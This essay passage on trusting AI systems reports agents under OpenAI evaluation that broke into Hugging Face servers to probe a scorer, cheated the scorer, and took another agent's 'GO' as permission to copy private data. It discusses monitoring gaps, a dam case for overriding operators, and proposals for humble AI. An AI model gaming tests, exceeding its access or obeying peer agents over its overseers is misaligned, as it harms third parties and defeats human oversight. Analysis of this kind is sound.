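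Nobody has reported any sign that the agents wanted to do harm for its own sake. OpenAI calls the attack a byproduct of their attempts to solve the tasks, and METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among these. Most of the agents already had the right answers by cheating, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they got them, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

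Someone relying on a powerful agent should worry at least as much about indifference as about ill will. Hugging Face, for example, suffered a serious break-in by agents that seem to have borne it no ill will.

Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Others called the activity unethical and refused to join in, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. A model can run as hundreds of agents that make different choices. Most of the agents here ran on the same model, yet someone who had watched one refuse would have learned little about what the next would do.

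The agents misbehaved while OpenAI was testing them and described what they were doing in readable text, so this was not a treacherous turn. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that they went to great lengths to fool the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They also knew they were being tested, but this didn't make them behave well. A model that recognises a test may do what it thinks the test rewards.

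OpenAI later measured how often a model would attack computer systems while attempting these tasks. With the instructions and surrounding software used for ChatGPT, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of what it was without them. An ordinary user could therefore have seen only good conduct from a model that behaved very differently during these evaluations, and the model wouldn't have been pretending. The simple contrast between good kings and imitators doesn't cover this case. A king may be mild for ten years because nothing has tempted him to act otherwise, and he may not know what he would do in a siege.

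OpenAI's account also shows that shaping a machine can go wrong. Attempts to get round the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do the same in July. Plato's teachers could have made the same mistake by praising a young guardian for winning without asking how he won.

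Most of these findings come from OpenAI, whose models did the damage. METR and Redwood took no payment and read about 1,300 records of what the agents did, including their chains of thought. But Greenblatt explains that their agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying the agents' behaviour in connection with the attack, and nearly all their data came from a single week. METR and Redwood did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check its report.

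OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. The company refined its monitoring using what it learned from this investigation, so catching the same incident is only modest evidence that the system would catch the next one. The monitors it had at the time were not running on these tests. One OpenAI team had noticed early signs in late May, when it saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Being able to inspect a machine helps only if someone looks and tells the person who can switch it off.

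### Claude's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, describing the character and conduct it wants Claude to have. Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority, during the current period of AI development, to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. Anthropic's main reason is that training is imperfect, so Claude might have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct them.

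The constitution then considers a harder case, in which Claude is right that overriding people would be good, and knows it. People might even agree if they could see what Claude sees. Since they can't, Anthropic still wants Claude to be an AI that they can rightly trust on the evidence they have. So besides being good, Claude should act in a way that justifies their trust given that evidence.

The objection is that this could stop a good agent from doing good. Imagine an AI system that controls the gates of a dam and concludes that its operators are about to flood a town by mistake. It warns them, but they don't believe it, and it could stop them by locking them out. If it is right and holds back, people will drown. Anthropic admits that its approach has drawbacks of this kind and that they may not be small.

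Its reply depends on what people can tell from outside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 AI systems each become certain that they should override the people in charge. Ninety-five are right, and each does 10 units of good. Five are wrong, and each does 1,000 units of harm. The total is 950 units of good and 5,000 of harm. If people can't tell the two groups apart, they have reason to want systems that never override them. One of the 95 might know that it was right, but people would see only that a system had taken control from them. A good system that took control would also set a precedent for bad ones, just as Locke feared that good princes set precedents for bad princes.

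This seems a good reason for people to want such an AI. It is less clear that this gives the AI a reason to follow the rule at the dam, where it could save the town now and the bad precedent might never matter. A good agent could accept the rule because it cares about people having control over what happens to them, as Pettit's good king might accept a parliament. If it cared only about results, it would keep looking for exceptions, as Hume's knave does, though from better motives.

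The people in charge of an AI may also be bad. Anthropic's constitution for Claude doesn't require it to obey whoever is in charge, and tells it not to help individuals or groups seize illegitimate power. The constitution notes that tyrants have needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could remove this need. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse, as one of those soldiers might. People would have reason to welcome such an AI, provided they could be sure it wouldn't go beyond refusing and try to take control itself.

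Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, so it can't show that Claude has them. An AI without those values could still follow the constitution closely for as long as people were able to enforce it. Anthropic also says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. That is reasonable, but the more power Claude can gain by behaving well, the weaker its good behaviour is as evidence of good values.

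### Human values and unlimited power

If people are to oversee machines because the machines' values may be wrong, one might ask whether anyone's values are good enough. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith considers Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would be a disaster if it controlled everything, and Yudkowsky thinks an AI with nearly human values could be one too. For example, if it had all our values except a dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with one perfect experience, repeated for ever.

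Two sets of values can agree in ordinary life and still differ enormously when someone pursues them to the limit. The writer Scott Alexander compares them to two train lines that share a track across the city and end up far apart. Carlsmith points out that this applies to people too. Some of his friends would be content with a future in which everyone had wonderful experiences that weren't real, which Yudkowsky counts as ruined. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who wants only to reduce suffering may both give to the same charity, but with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might eliminate everything that can suffer.

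If small differences in values ruin everything, then nobody should trust anyone else with unlimited power. People shouldn't even trust their own future selves, since a book or a love affair might change what they value. Carlsmith calls this an even deeper atheism. He doesn't hold the view or attribute it to Yudkowsky, and he expects many people would do much better with the universe than a paperclip machine would. But he thinks it is hard to say why the argument should apply to machines but not to humans. One possible reason is that humans would agree if they reflected for long enough, but this is a convenient thing to believe, and nobody has shown it.

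Carlsmith concludes that part of the problem is imagining that anyone has so much power. People with different values live together fairly well now, partly because none of them is strong enough to impose a whole vision of the future on the rest. On this view, the farmer asks too much if he wants a king whose values would be safe in an absolute ruler. There may be no such king, so he would do better to look for a decent one and keep the parliament to limit the king's power.

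As Carlsmith says, a balance of power doesn't solve everything. If many machines held nearly all the power and none of them cared about people, they might keep peace among themselves and still treat people badly. A reader of the essay objected that new agents with different values needn't make anyone worse off. Population growth adds such agents, and the reader doubted that life would be better among 800 million people than among 8 billion. This is a fair point against treating every difference in values as a threat, but each of those new people is about as strong as the rest of us and needs our help to live well. The reader accepted that things could go badly if AI systems were warlike or formed a natural coalition against humans.

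### A humble superintelligence

An AI system might still become much more powerful than people, and its character would then matter a great deal. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think such a system would almost certainly destroy humanity. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees that the danger is significant but thinks people might design the system to be humble, cautious and multilateral.

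A humble system would take seriously the chance that it was wrong, even when it disagreed with people who knew far less. Schwitzgebel compares such a system to a philosophy professor who could out-argue any student about Kant but admits that a student may be right about a passage. The professor can stay humble by imagining another expert who disagrees, and a superintelligent system could imagine another superintelligence that disagrees with it. A cautious system would try a small change first and wait to see what happened. A multilateral system would seek approval before acting from others, including people and AI systems with different goals, and would not manipulate them to get it.

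Schwitzgebel thinks ordinary ways of reasoning about consequences make everyone "a decider for the world". Suppose 100 agents could each bring about some drastic change, and 99 of them think it would be a disaster. If each does what it thinks best, the one that disagrees will bring the change about anyway. He finds a precedent for caution in Edmund Burke, who warned after the French Revolution that sudden changes to old institutions have effects nobody can foresee. Superintelligent systems would have this problem too, since none could reliably predict what the others would do.

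Schwitzgebel's other precedent, from Daoism, is less reassuring. A Daoist superintelligence might value human beings as a nature lover values wild animals, and leave us to live our sometimes painful lives. Jared Harris commented that such a system might start preserving us as part of the scenery, or manage us without our noticing, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. It might also make decisions about us without consulting us, as people usually do with wild animals.

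The main difficulty with the proposal is that people would also have to detect humility. A bad machine could act humbly during tests, although some kinds of humility would be harder to fake, such as giving others a working veto. Caution can also do harm. If 99 agents wrongly thought that a plague was harmless, the one that knew better would have to wait while people died. This harm is much like that of holding back at the dam, and it may be worth accepting for the same reason.

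It also matters whose approval a multilateral agent seeks. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent asked the others to hold off while it prepared to copy a dataset, and another reasoned that it should wait for a "GO" and ask permission. The agents were consulting one another quite carefully by then, but none of them had the right to let anyone into Hugging Face's servers.
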